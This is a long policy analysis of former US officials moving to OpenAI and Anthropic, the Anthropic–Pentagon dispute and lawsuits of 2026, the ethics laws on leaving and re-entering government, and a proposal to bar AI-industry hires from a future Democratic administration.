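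Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, an increase of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. They also favoured other firms in the same ZIP code as their later employer. The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to look for work. This suggests that they were trying to please possible employers in general. The patents they granted to their later employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from other patents, a common sign of lower quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not think anyone needed to make a deal, because a tacit understanding would have the same effect.

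Research on agency heads gives a very different impression. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) covers the heads of 50 federal agencies that issue fines, from 2000 to 2022. It defines revolving-door regulators as those who worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after the post. The agencies they led regulated more and enforced the rules more strictly. An earlier draft, *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024), puts the difference at 53% more enforcement actions a year and penalties worth 486% more. A few huge fines can distort the penalty total, so the number of actions is the better guide.

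These results are compatible with the findings on patents. A patent examiner makes thousands of small decisions that hardly anyone checks and can do a favour at little risk, while the head of an agency works in public and may get a better job by being tough. The researchers also measured different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann knew which firm each examiner later joined, whereas Duchin and colleagues measured an agency's total activity. An agency could fine more companies overall and still be lenient with the one its head hoped to join.

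Strict regulation can also benefit the regulator. Duchin and Wang found that agencies under revolving-door heads were 45% to 60% more likely to issue rules of above-average complexity. Complex rules raise the market value of people who understand them, which the researchers call "bureaucratic capital". A regulator who builds up this capital isn't favouring the industry, but isn't necessarily serving the public either.

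Dardari's proposal to keep former AI employees out of government depends on the assumption that they would favour the industry when they returned. Duchin and colleagues' findings on agency heads who had worked in business count against that as a general rule, although their "private sector" includes any business, not just the one the agency regulates. The older research on the Federal Communications Commission is also more divided than Gormley's 1979 result suggests. According to Emery and Faccio, a later study by Jeffrey Cohen found that commissioners' industry backgrounds did little to explain how they voted. Other research, including work by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, points towards leniency. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) discusses their study of post-employment limits.

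Duchin and Wang's figures also support the simplest explanation for the AI hires, that many officials were looking for work. Senior regulators were 86% more likely to move between government and business after the presidency changed parties. Those who did not support the new president's party were about twice as likely as usual to leave for the private sector. Some officials would have moved after January 2025 regardless of what AI companies wanted from Washington.

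### How well the findings fit AI companies

In *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Eckstein and colleagues argue that the effects of the revolving door depend partly on the agency. They contrast the patent office, where the evidence suggests that firms captured their regulators, with the SEC, where other researchers worry about cultural bias among division heads. Most of the officials Dardari names came from the White House, the Pentagon and the State and Commerce departments. Unlike patent examiners, they did not routinely decide applications from companies such as OpenAI or Meta, so the patent results are a poor guide to what they did in office. Emery and Faccio's work is more relevant because it includes those agencies and concerns contracts.

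Emery and Faccio's sample consists of people in top corporate positions, whereas many people in the tracker are policy or sales staff. The two groups are more alike than this suggests, because common titles in BoardEx include vice president, adviser and manager as well as chief executive. Paul Nakasone, who became an OpenAI director in the year he left the National Security Agency, would clearly qualify for the sample. Sasha Baker, as head of national security policy, might qualify, but a manager of a child safety project probably would not. If influence depends on rank, the average gain from the people in the tracker should be smaller than the gain Emery and Faccio measured.

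People with junior rank or vague titles can still be useful for influence, though. d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, studied former members of Congress and senior congressional staff who joined lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists. The firms' lobbying revenue rose by 10% to 20%, about as much as when they hired a typical registered lobbyist. Unregistered employees who had not worked in Congress brought no similar gain. After one law firm hired Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader in the Senate, as a policy adviser in 2004, its lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million to $6.6 million in a year.

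This is relevant to people such as Morgan Dwyer, who shapes OpenAI's policy positions and may never need to register, because it suggests that clients will pay for unregistered former insiders. But d'Este and colleagues measured fees, not changes in the law, and their subjects came from Congress, where contacts tend to last longer than among a president's appointees.

The AI industry's youth also affects why its companies might hire former officials. Emery and Faccio found that companies tended to hire more former officials after an agency had tightened its rules. Their figures for 2000 to 2018 put software publishing and computing infrastructure among the ten least regulated of the industries they ranked. Federal rules contained about 276 binding requirements for software publishers and 70,000 for makers of pesticides and fertilisers. An AI company has fewer federal rules to follow than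 a chemical company, and much more to gain from influencing rules that officials have yet to write. The innocent explanation, that companies hire former officials for help with compliance, is therefore somewhat weaker for AI than for banks, though AI companies still have to deal with export controls, state laws, European regulation and the security requirements of government customers.

The AI companies' contracts also differ from those in Emery and Faccio's study. The average company in the study had less than a 3% chance of selling to a given agency in a given year. The Pentagon wanted models from every leading AI developer in 2025, so OpenAI's chance was already far higher, and a gain of two percentage points would hardly have mattered. Former officials could make more difference at agencies that have not yet decided whether to buy AI or from whom, such as the civilian agencies that Joel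 Meyer deals with for Anthropic. The study's data probably include few "other transaction" agreements, the looser kind that OpenAI and Anthropic signed, so its results may also understate what a well-connected negotiator can achieve under them.

The hardest problem is establishing cause and effect. Emery and Faccio call their main findings descriptive, and their fixed effects cannot control for a company's decision to start selling to a particular agency. OpenAI made such a decision when it dropped its ban on military uses, a month before it hired Katrina Mulligan. An event study that included its Pentagon agreement would show a gain after the hire, even if the policy change had led to both the hire and the agreement.

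## How the hires fared under the Trump administration

The research on changes of the party in power implies that former Biden officials lost much of their value as contacts when Trump took office. Some of Anthropic's Biden hires may even have hurt the company's standing with the White House. OpenAI hired more former Biden officials than Anthropic did, yet it won an agreement for classified military work on the day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

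### Anthropic and the White House in 2025

Anthropic hired several former Biden staffers early in 2025. This irritated the people working on AI in Trump's administration, two people familiar with the situation told The Information. By June, after a search of several months, the company was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job, but it instead promoted Sarah Heck, an employee who had worked in Obama's administration. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said another hire would report to Heck and be the company's main contact in Washington, but he declined to say which party that person came from.

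The two sources are anonymous, and irritation is much less serious than a lost contract. Even so, Anthropic had almost signed up a Republican and chose someone from the Obama administration instead, which a company that simply wanted friends in power would not have done.

The quarrel became public in October 2025, after Clark published an essay warning about unpredictable AI systems. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring people into supporting rules that would hold back start-ups. A couple of days later he said the company had consistently presented itself as a foe of the administration, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*.

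Sacks had many reasons to object to Anthropic besides its staff. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, describes a year of disputes. The administration wanted a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Anthropic opposed. Anthropic was also the only major AI developer to back California's SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord".

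On 21 October Amodei replied with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly and listed common ground between Anthropic and the administration, including federal contracts, support for Trump's AI Action Plan and a preference for a single national standard. He also mentioned that Anthropic had hired senior officials from Trump's first administration. Sacks's published complaints that month were about policy and publicity, so Amodei probably brought up hiring because he thought the White House cared about it.

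Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use. Republicans also still listened to people who had worked under Biden. On 2 December Tarun Chhabra, the former National Security Council official who now leads Anthropic's national security policy, testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by the Republican Pete Ricketts. Many Republicans share his views on the subject of his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). Chhabra did not need an ally in the White House to be useful to Anthropic in this way.

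### The break with the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude to run weapons that kill without human control or to spy on Americans en masse. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth told the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a court opinion.

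Anthropic refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) stressed that Anthropic had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The next day Trump accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board. If the company hoped this would win it goodwill, it got very little.

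On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Amodei argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the label covered only work done directly under the department's contracts and did not affect most customers. Anthropic has since estimated its losses at billions of dollars.

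On 1 March, Sacks wrote on X that Biden's AI staffers had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. The post had nearly 60 million views. Anthropic had already rejected Hegseth's terms and Trump had announced the ban, but Hegseth had not yet made his declaration. The post is good evidence that the hires still annoyed Sacks, but only weak evidence that they had caused the break.

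### The lawsuits and the partial thaw

Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. It has won one case and lost the other.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that she called the government's actions "illegal and baseless" but suspended her ruling for seven days so the Justice Department could appeal. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order by Hegseth that stopped military contractors from doing any business with the company.

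On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label. Two of the three judges on the panel held that Hegseth had acted reasonably, because a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation, and rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases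 since 2018.

The two courts disagreed about whether Hegseth had broken the law. But in Reuters' account, both rulings concern Anthropic's views and the limits it set on military use, not the people it had hired.

Other parts of the government found it hard to do without Anthropic. In the spring of 2026, agencies began testing Mythos, its most advanced model, for cybersecurity, and the White House started to repair relations with the company. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* that agencies look for exceptions when they do not want another agency's failed negotiation to bind them. Hegseth remained hostile and told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company.

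A second dispute followed in June, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to withdraw them. Sacks was by then stepping back from daily work on AI, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), so his dislike of Anthropic does not fully explain its troubles. Lutnick's department lifted the controls about three weeks later, after Anthropic made security commitments.

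Chhabra had helped design American export controls under Biden, and Elizabeth Kelly had run an institute inside the Commerce Department. If former officials could protect a company from their old agencies, Anthropic should have been unusually safe from this dispute. Their knowledge may have helped settle it quickly, but events in the same period suggest a simpler explanation, that the government wanted the models.

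### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the evening of 27 February, a few hours after Anthropic's removal, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026). The agreement's limits sound much like Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company says the agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's had.

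The contract nevertheless allows the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", which is essentially the term Anthropic refused. It bars the models from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the restriction.

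OpenAI also relies on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. OpenAI runs the safety software itself, and its staff with security clearances take part in the work. These safeguards go beyond a contract that only lists forbidden uses, but outsiders cannot easily judge them because the company published only selected passages.

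On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition to the contract that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. The department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the models. OpenAI said it had asked the government to offer every AI developer the same terms and had told it that Anthropic did not deserve the supply chain label.

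### What the contrast suggests

In August 2026, the tracker listed 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI and 14 at Anthropic. If Trump's administration had punished companies just for hiring such people, OpenAI should have been in at least as much trouble as Anthropic. Policy seems much more likely to have mattered most. OpenAI accepted the wording that Hegseth demanded and had sided with the administration on SB 53 and preemption, while Anthropic had opposed the administration on all three.

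OpenAI says its contract has stronger guardrails than Anthropic's did. If that is true, the guardrails alone cannot explain why Hegseth accepted OpenAI and blacklisted Anthropic. Either OpenAI's guardrails are weaker than it believes, or Hegseth cared about who has the final say over a military use, or the administration already distrusted Anthropic. The Biden hires could have contributed to that distrust.

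The hires also differed in timing and background, which the totals don't reflect. OpenAI's four best-documented hires joined in 2024 from the Pentagon or the chip subsidy programme. Anthropic hired Chhabra from the White House just as Trump's people were arriving to replace Biden's technology policy with their own, and they would naturally have noticed. OpenAI also had Republican lobbyists and a president, Greg Brockman, who was a major donor to Trump's side, so its twenty-two Democrats may look less partisan than Anthropic's fourteen.

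The two companies differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle the matter. The most useful comparison would be with a company that refused Hegseth's terms but employed hardly any former Biden officials. If that company had lost its contract but received no label, Anthropic's staff would look like part of the reason it was labelled. The two causes may not be separate in any case, because a company that favours AI safety rules and export controls will tend to hire the people who worked on them, and most of those people served under Biden.

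Dardari's analysis came out five months after Hegseth's declaration and does not mention it. It describes Anthropic as hiring "in lockstep" with OpenAI, which is fair as a description of their hiring. But an account of what companies gain from former officials ought to discuss the company that hired 14 of them and then lost its military business. Dardari could reply that the gains are meant to come under the next Democratic president. In that case, Anthropic endured several difficult years for them, and its fight with Trump may do more for its standing among Democrats than any of the 14 hires.

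### Hiring from Trump's side

Both companies have also hired from Trump's administrations. On 9 October 2026 the Chinese news service 财联社 reported that Anthropic had appointed at least two former Trump officials that year and OpenAI at least three. The table lists four people the companies had recruited by then, along with Dan Driscoll, who moved to OpenAI in November.

| Person | Post under Trump | Company | Joined | New role |
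|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff, first term | Anthropic | February 2026 | Board member |
| Dean Ball | Senior AI adviser, White House science office | OpenAI | July 2026 | Head of Strategic Futures, a policy team |
| Sihao Huang | Leader of the AI team, White House science office | Anthropic | September 2026 | Head of frontier compute strategy |
| Thomas Lind | AI policy, Office of the National Cyber Director | OpenAI | By early October 2026 | Cybersecurity and strategic risk |
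| Dan Driscoll | Secretary of the Army | OpenAI | November 2026 | Senior counselor for national security modernization |

Driscoll's case raises the usual worries about the revolving door more sharply than most of the Biden hires do. He joined OpenAI two months after leaving the Pentagon, a shorter gap than Scott Gottlieb left before joining Pfizer. In office he pushed the military to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, a change that would help companies such as OpenAI. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Gwanhoo Lee of American University, who sees the hire as part of a trend of recruiting senior officials to strengthen OpenAI's relationship and business with the government.

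OpenAI now employs both Trump's former Army secretary and Katrina Mulligan, who was chief of staff to Biden's Army secretary. Trump's former secretary would be an odd choice if OpenAI wanted access to Hegseth, because he resigned after widely reported clashes with Hegseth over promotions and modernization. He does know the Army well, and OpenAI says he will advise its partners in government and business, including those in allied countries.

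Ball also has some independence from the industry. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump's AI-policy architect* (2026) describes him as a frequent critic of both AI companies and government, and he kept a post at a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. His team studies the risks of advanced AI and its effects on jobs. Still, he was a main author of the administration's AI plan, and OpenAI announced his appointment about a week after Lutnick's controls hit Anthropic.

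Anthropic has also hired outside Republican help through Ballard Partners, though the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026) notes that the company uses lobbying firms from both parties.

Both companies kept hiring from the Democratic side. During its dispute with the government, Anthropic chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer, a role that includes relations with the US government. Cuéllar had worked in Obama's White House, and a study he co-led helped shape SB 53, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. His friend Oren Cass, who founded a conservative think tank, told Reuters that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" about the administration's positions. OpenAI reportedly hired Jessica Schumer, daughter of the Senate Democratic leader, in September 2026.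 *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer's daughter amid regulatory talks* (Valora, 2026) connects the move to an expansion of OpenAI's policy team during the fights in Congress over AI rules.

### Buying access or buying knowledge

One reading is that AI companies buy access to whoever governs, and they have good reason to. Michelle Nie Duncan, a visiting researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, told 财联社 that the administration can hurt or help AI companies through purchasing, supply chain labels and export controls, and is willing to use all of these. In her view, the companies learned from Anthropic's troubles that they benefit from good relations with the White House. Anthropic's behaviour since early 2026 fits this reading fairly well. It appointed Liddell and hired Ballard and then Huang, and Amodei has had dinner with Trump.

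The other reading is that the companies need people who know how government works, whichever party they served. This better explains why Anthropic kept hiring Democrats in 2025, even though they had little influence with Trump and may have annoyed his staff. It also explains hires with no obvious political use. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from the intelligence agencies because foreign governments are trying to spy on them. A former CIA officer who can catch spies would be useful under any president.

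Neither access nor expertise explains every case, and the same person can provide both. Access is the better explanation for Ballard Partners, since a company can get policy expertise elsewhere and Ballard stands out for its closeness to Trump. Expertise seems at least as important as access for Huang, who coordinated semiconductor policy at the White House and whose new job concerns computing power.

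The officials have their own reasons to move. Nie Duncan pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, in what could be among the largest share offerings ever. She also thinks that officials who want to shape the rules for AI often have more influence inside the companies than in government. Mulligan gave a similar reason for leaving the Pentagon, and it applies equally to Republicans.

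### Critics on the left and right

Sacks and the Revolving Door Project object to some of the same people for nearly opposite reasons. Sacks posted his remark about Biden's staffers in reply to a 2024 interview with the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen had claimed that Biden's officials wanted to restrict AI to two or three large companies under government control and would not allow start-ups to exist. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that campaigns against what it regards as censorship, added that the officials behind this agenda now work for Anthropic, but did not name any of them. Andreessen's claim about the meetings rests on his own recollection.

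These conservatives fear that the former officials would control AI too tightly if they returned to power, while Dardari fears they would be too lenient. Both predictions could be correct about different people, but they can hardly both be correct about Chhabra. His record on export controls, under Biden and at Anthropic, suggests that he is more likely to favor strict rules than lax ones, at least on that subject.

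Both sides suspect that large AI companies and friendly officials will write rules that suit each other. The Revolving Door Project could have used Sacks's phrase "regulatory capture" itself. It has put Sacks on its list of AI villains, and it complains in its tracker of Trump's "coziness with AI oligarchs". It applies the same suspicion to Republicans such as Ball. By the project's standards, Sacks would have been a poor choice to guard against capture because he was an investor before he became an adviser.

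## The law and the proposal to keep these officials out

American law mostly restricts what people who leave government for industry can do in their new jobs, rather than which jobs they can take, and almost nothing in it stops a president from hiring them again. Dardari's proposal would go much further.

### Limits after leaving government

The main rules are in section 207 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, and breaking them is a crime. No one who has worked in the executive branch may ever try to influence a federal agency or court on someone else's behalf over a particular matter that they worked on personally and substantially, if it involved specific parties at the time. This covers matters such as contracts and investigations, but usually not policies for a whole industry.

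The permanent limit would bar Elizabeth Kelly, for example, from representing Anthropic to the government over the testing agreement her institute made with the company, if she worked on the agreement herself. It probably leaves Tarun Chhabra free to argue about export controls, because his work on them looks more like general policy.

For two years, former employees also may not lobby on specific matters that were pending under their responsibility in their last year in office, even if they never personally worked on them.

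Senior officials have a further cooling-off period of one year, during which they may not contact their old department or agency on anyone's behalf to seek official action, whatever the subject. This applies to generals and admirals, some White House staff, everyone on the Executive Schedule (the pay scale for top appointees), and anyone whose basic pay is at least 86.5% of the schedule's second-highest level, or about $195,000 in 2025. Cabinet secretaries and the most senior White House staff have a two-year period, during which they may not approach Executive Schedule appointees at any other agency either. The tracker includes people well below these ranks. Jared Lang, the Homeland Security policy adviser who went to Palantir, may never have earned enough for a cooling-off period to apply.

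Section 207 lets a former official start at OpenAI the day after leaving government and tell colleagues whom to call at the old agency, when to call and what to say. The law restricts such advice only in a few areas, such as trade and treaty negotiations. Its limits on former executive officials also don't cover contact with Congress, so Chhabra could testify to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 without waiting for any restriction to expire, and Benjamin Merkel could immediately resume contact with the senators he had dealt with for Biden.

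Emery and Faccio found that companies were more likely to win a contract if they hired people who had left an agency within the previous two years. For most senior officials, the general ban on contact covers only the first of those two years.

The law on government purchasing comes closest to banning a job outright. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on former official's acceptance of compensation from contractor*, part of the Procurement Integrity Act, some officials may not take pay from a contractor as an employee, director or consultant for one year after helping to select it for a contract worth more than $10 million. The Justice Department's *Procurement Integrity* also lists program managers and anyone who approved a payment or settled a claim above the same amount, so decisions made long after the award can also trigger the ban. But the contractor may hire the person into a division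 or affiliate that does not make the same or a similar product.

This ban fits purchasing jobs like Darleen Druyun's, but none of the officials Dardari names held such a job. Morgan Dwyer comes closest in the amount of money involved. According to the Revolving Door Project, Dwyer directed the creation of a $39 billion portfolio of investments in chip manufacturing before joining OpenAI. But those investments were subsidies, and the ban applies to purchasing contracts.

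### The Pentagon's extra limits

Former Pentagon officials also face lobbying limits that Republican senator John McCain introduced in 2017. Officers with one or two stars and civilians of similar rank may not lobby the department for one year, and those of higher rank may not for two years, according to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings. They also may not lobby other executive agencies about defense matters.

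Sasha Baker was probably senior enough for one of these periods to apply, but even the longer one would have ended by August 2026. The two-year limit should keep Dan Driscoll, Trump's former Army secretary, from lobbying the department for OpenAI until about September 2028.

As written, the McCain limits also cover behind-the-scenes work, such as research and planning for someone else's lobbying. Levine, Barna and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Certain Ethics Requirements on DOD Hiring, Retention, and Operations*, a study that Congress ordered, found that the Pentagon interprets this part to cover only lobbying at other agencies. A former Pentagon official at an AI company may therefore help colleagues prepare a pitch to the Pentagon but not one to the Commerce Department about a defense matter, which is nearly the opposite of what a critic of the revolving door would want.

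Levine and colleagues think the ban on backstage work has little to do with preventing improper influence. That is doubtful, because D'Este and colleagues' results on unregistered former insiders suggest that clients will pay for this kind of help. The complaint that the rules are confusing is more convincing. To know whether a conversation is legal, a former official has to understand four categories of forbidden communication and nineteen exceptions, and know how the person they are talking to got their job.

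In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to remove the ban on behind-the-scenes work and to confine the two-year limit to the military agency or Pentagon office where the person had served. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more* quotes Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of military spending, who called the Pentagon's reasons a "cop-out" because people routinely get around cooling-off periods by "consulting". Public Citizen suspected that Pentagon leaders who came from industry were protecting their own job prospects. Congress did not accept a similar request in 2020. Under the new proposal, someone like Driscoll still could not lobby the Army but could lobby the office that signed the 2025 AI agreements for the whole department.

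The Pentagon also holds records that could help test Dardari's argument. According to POGO's *Defense Lobbying Ban Might Drain Pentagon Swamp*, a 2008 law required the Pentagon to keep its ethics opinions in a central database for at least five years, and required contractors to ensure that the former Pentagon staff they hire ask for these opinions. If researchers could obtain the opinions, they might learn what work the former officials expected to do.

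### Biden's ethics pledge

Biden's political appointees accepted stricter limits under a pledge he set by executive order in January 2021. Senior appointees promised to observe the ban on contacting their old agency for two years instead of one. They also promised not to lobby behind the scenes in support of such contacts during the first year. The pledge temporarily closed one of the main gaps in section 207.

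Trump rescinded Biden's ethics requirements on the day he took office in January 2025 and did not replace them with a new pledge, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *On Day One of His Presidency, Trump Ignored Yet Another Ethics Norm*. The pledges depended on Biden's order, so the government had little left to enforce once it was gone. Appointees who left that day were bound only by ordinary law, and those who had left in 2024, such as Baker, were released from the remaining months of their pledge. Trump administration staff resented Anthropic's Biden hires, but the administration had removed the strictest limits on what those hires could do.

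The Revolving Door Project had already criticized the pledge as weak. Eckstein and colleagues quote a 2024 paper in which two of its researchers called Biden's order "only a modest step up" from earlier presidents' requirements and objected that it did not make appointees sell their investments.

### Coming back into government

When someone returns to government from industry, the law restricts their work based on the financial ties they still have. Section 208 of Title 18 makes it a crime for officials to take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests, or those of a spouse or minor child. Shares in a former employer count, apart from small holdings in listed companies. Section 208 also covers matters affecting a company with which the official is negotiating for a job. It can apply to general policy as well as contracts, if the policy affects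 a distinct group of companies. An official with a large stake in OpenAI could not work on a rule for the leading AI developers, even if the rule did not mention OpenAI.

A weaker rule covers the former employer itself. For a year after leaving a company, an official should normally stay out of contracts, lawsuits and other specific matters to which the company is a party. The agency can waive this if it needs the person badly enough. Biden's pledge was tougher on this too. For two years after their appointment, officials could not take part in specific matters involving anyone who had employed them in the two years before it. The Interior Department's *Summary of Ethics Pledge for Political Appointees Executive Order No. 13989* explains that this included most meetings with the old employer about official business.

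Suppose a senior Commerce Department official left on 20 January 2025, joined an AI company soon afterwards and still works there in January 2029, when a new Democratic president offers the official a job.

| Rule | Position in January 2029 |
|---|---|
| One-year ban on contacting the Commerce Department for the company | Ended in January 2026 |
| Two-year ban on lobbying over specific matters under the official's responsibility | Ended in January 2027 |
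| One-year ban on pay from a contractor | Ended by January 2026, if it ever applied |
| Biden's ethics pledge | Revoked on the day the official left |
| Permanent ban on lobbying over specific matters the official worked on | Still applies to work for the company, but not to work for the government |
| Ban on acting where the official has a financial interest | Applies from the first day, until the official sells the shares |
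| Recusal from the company's own contracts and cases | Normally applies for a year after leaving the company |
| A new president's ethics pledge | Up to the president |

A former Pentagon official would be in much the same position, because the McCain limits would have ended by January 2027. Either official could have lobbied with almost no restrictions for about two years before the offer came. Even the permanent limit would not interfere with the new job, because section 207 exempts people who act for the United States.

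The official's shares would be the largest legal obstacle. After four years at OpenAI or Anthropic, they might be most of what the official owned, and section 208 would rule out much of the work on AI policy until the official sold them. Selling should be fairly easy if the companies have gone public by then, as both were preparing to do, and the tax code lets officials who must sell for this reason postpone their capital gains tax. After the sale, the official could start in the first week on the job to write rules for the whole AI industry, including the former employer.

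These rules do not address Jeff Hauser's worry about losing distance. An official with no shares in a company and no job offer from it may still share its views or hope to return there.

### What Dardari proposes

Dardari's analysis for the Revolving Door Project calls for a Democratic administration without "high-level revolvers from AI industry firms", above all in AI policy and procurement. This would not need a new law, because a president chooses the appointees and can turn someone down for almost any reason. The transition team could adopt the proposal as a private hiring policy, but such a policy would be easy to abandon when a friend wants a job.

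The proposal is vague about several things a transition team would have to settle. Dardari does not define "high-level" or say how long the exclusion should last. Someone who left Anthropic in 2027 to teach at a university would have been away from the company for over a year by January 2029. The tracker lists people who work in the industry now, which suggests this person would drop off it, but Dardari doesn't say whether leaving the industry would be enough to end the exclusion. It is also unclear whether two months at a startup would count the same as four years at OpenAI.

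The group has been more specific about other parts of government. In *The Revolving Door In Federal Antitrust Enforcement*, Beaty (2022) called for restrictions on hiring lawyers with deep ties to companies accused of anticompetitive conduct, and for longer limits on what staff may do after leaving. Beaty also wanted to prosecute people who break the ethics rules, increase the antitrust agencies' budgets and promote more staff from within.

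That report had better evidence than the AI tracker has. Beaty used freedom-of-information requests to get lists of staff who had left the Justice Department's civil merger section and two bureaus of the Federal Trade Commission, then looked up where they went. More than 60% had gone to large corporate law firms, economic consultancies or companies that grow through mergers. Because Beaty started with everyone who had left, this figure is a share of all departures from those offices. It is far higher than the roughly 2% of Biden's officials who appear in the tracker, though merger lawyers have fewer kinds of employer to choose from than the average official.

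### What the polls support

Dardari argues that most Americans want strong regulation of AI and that a Democratic administration should provide it. Polling on data centers firmly supports Dardari's view. Gallup found 70% opposed to building them nearby, and opposition seems to be growing. Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative, according to the title of a September 2026 Pew Research Center article that POGO links to.

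Support for regulation is probably broad too, though the 45% in the tracker's poll on AI and children is weaker evidence for it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that Americans "are demanding accountability, transparency, and regulation". Steinhauser is an advocate, but lawmakers have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, which suggests they have noticed some demand. The American Action Forum, a think tank that tracks the bills, classes about half as attempts to reduce harm from AI.

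These polls do not establish Dardari's conclusion. Someone who wants strict rules for AI companies might not want a former OpenAI employee to write them, or might think a former employee would know where the companies hide things. A better test would be to ask voters whether a president should appoint people who have worked for AI companies, and whether their answer changes if the person had earlier served in government or favours strict rules.

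### Expertise, and the people who lost their jobs

By 2029 many of the people who understand AI companies best will have worked for one. Former officials told Levine and colleagues in interviews that they were useful go-betweens, who explain the government's needs to companies and the companies' technology to the government. Someone who returned to government would presumably be useful in the same way.

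In the report on antitrust, Beaty replied that agencies should develop their own experts and reward staff who stay. The plan is sensible but slow, and the government has been losing the senior career staff it would need. But about 98% of Biden's officials do not appear in the tracker. A president who excluded everyone on it could still look for candidates in universities, in state governments and among the remaining Biden officials, though most of those officials never worked on AI.

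The expertise argument is also weaker for procurement posts than for general policy posts. Levine and colleagues point out that an expert the Pentagon recruits can be less useful for a while because they have to stay out of their former employer's business. Someone who leaves OpenAI to buy AI for the government, and has to stay out of every decision about OpenAI, will miss many of the decisions that matter. The government would therefore lose little by applying Dardari's exclusion to procurement posts. It would lose more by applying it to general policy posts, where the former employee's knowledge is useful and the recusal rules rarely apply.

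Another objection is that keeping these officials out would be unfair, because many lost their jobs in 2025 just as AI companies were hiring. The researchers reply that such people could have worked elsewhere, and Levine and colleagues' figures on former senior defense officials give this some support. Only about a quarter of those defense officials worked for the hundred largest defense contractors, while roughly a third worked for nonprofits, think tanks, universities and similar bodies. But the figures are from before 2025, and universities and nonprofits cannot have had room for everyone who was looking for work that year.

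The people in the tracker also took their jobs before Dardari proposed a penalty for doing so. Someone who joined Anthropic in March 2025 had no reason to think the move would end a career in government, since earlier Democratic presidents had routinely appointed people from business. A president could meet this objection by applying the exclusion only to people who join AI companies after a fixed future date. That would be fairer, but it would exempt everyone now on the list, and Dardari wants them excluded.

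### Whether limits put people off public service

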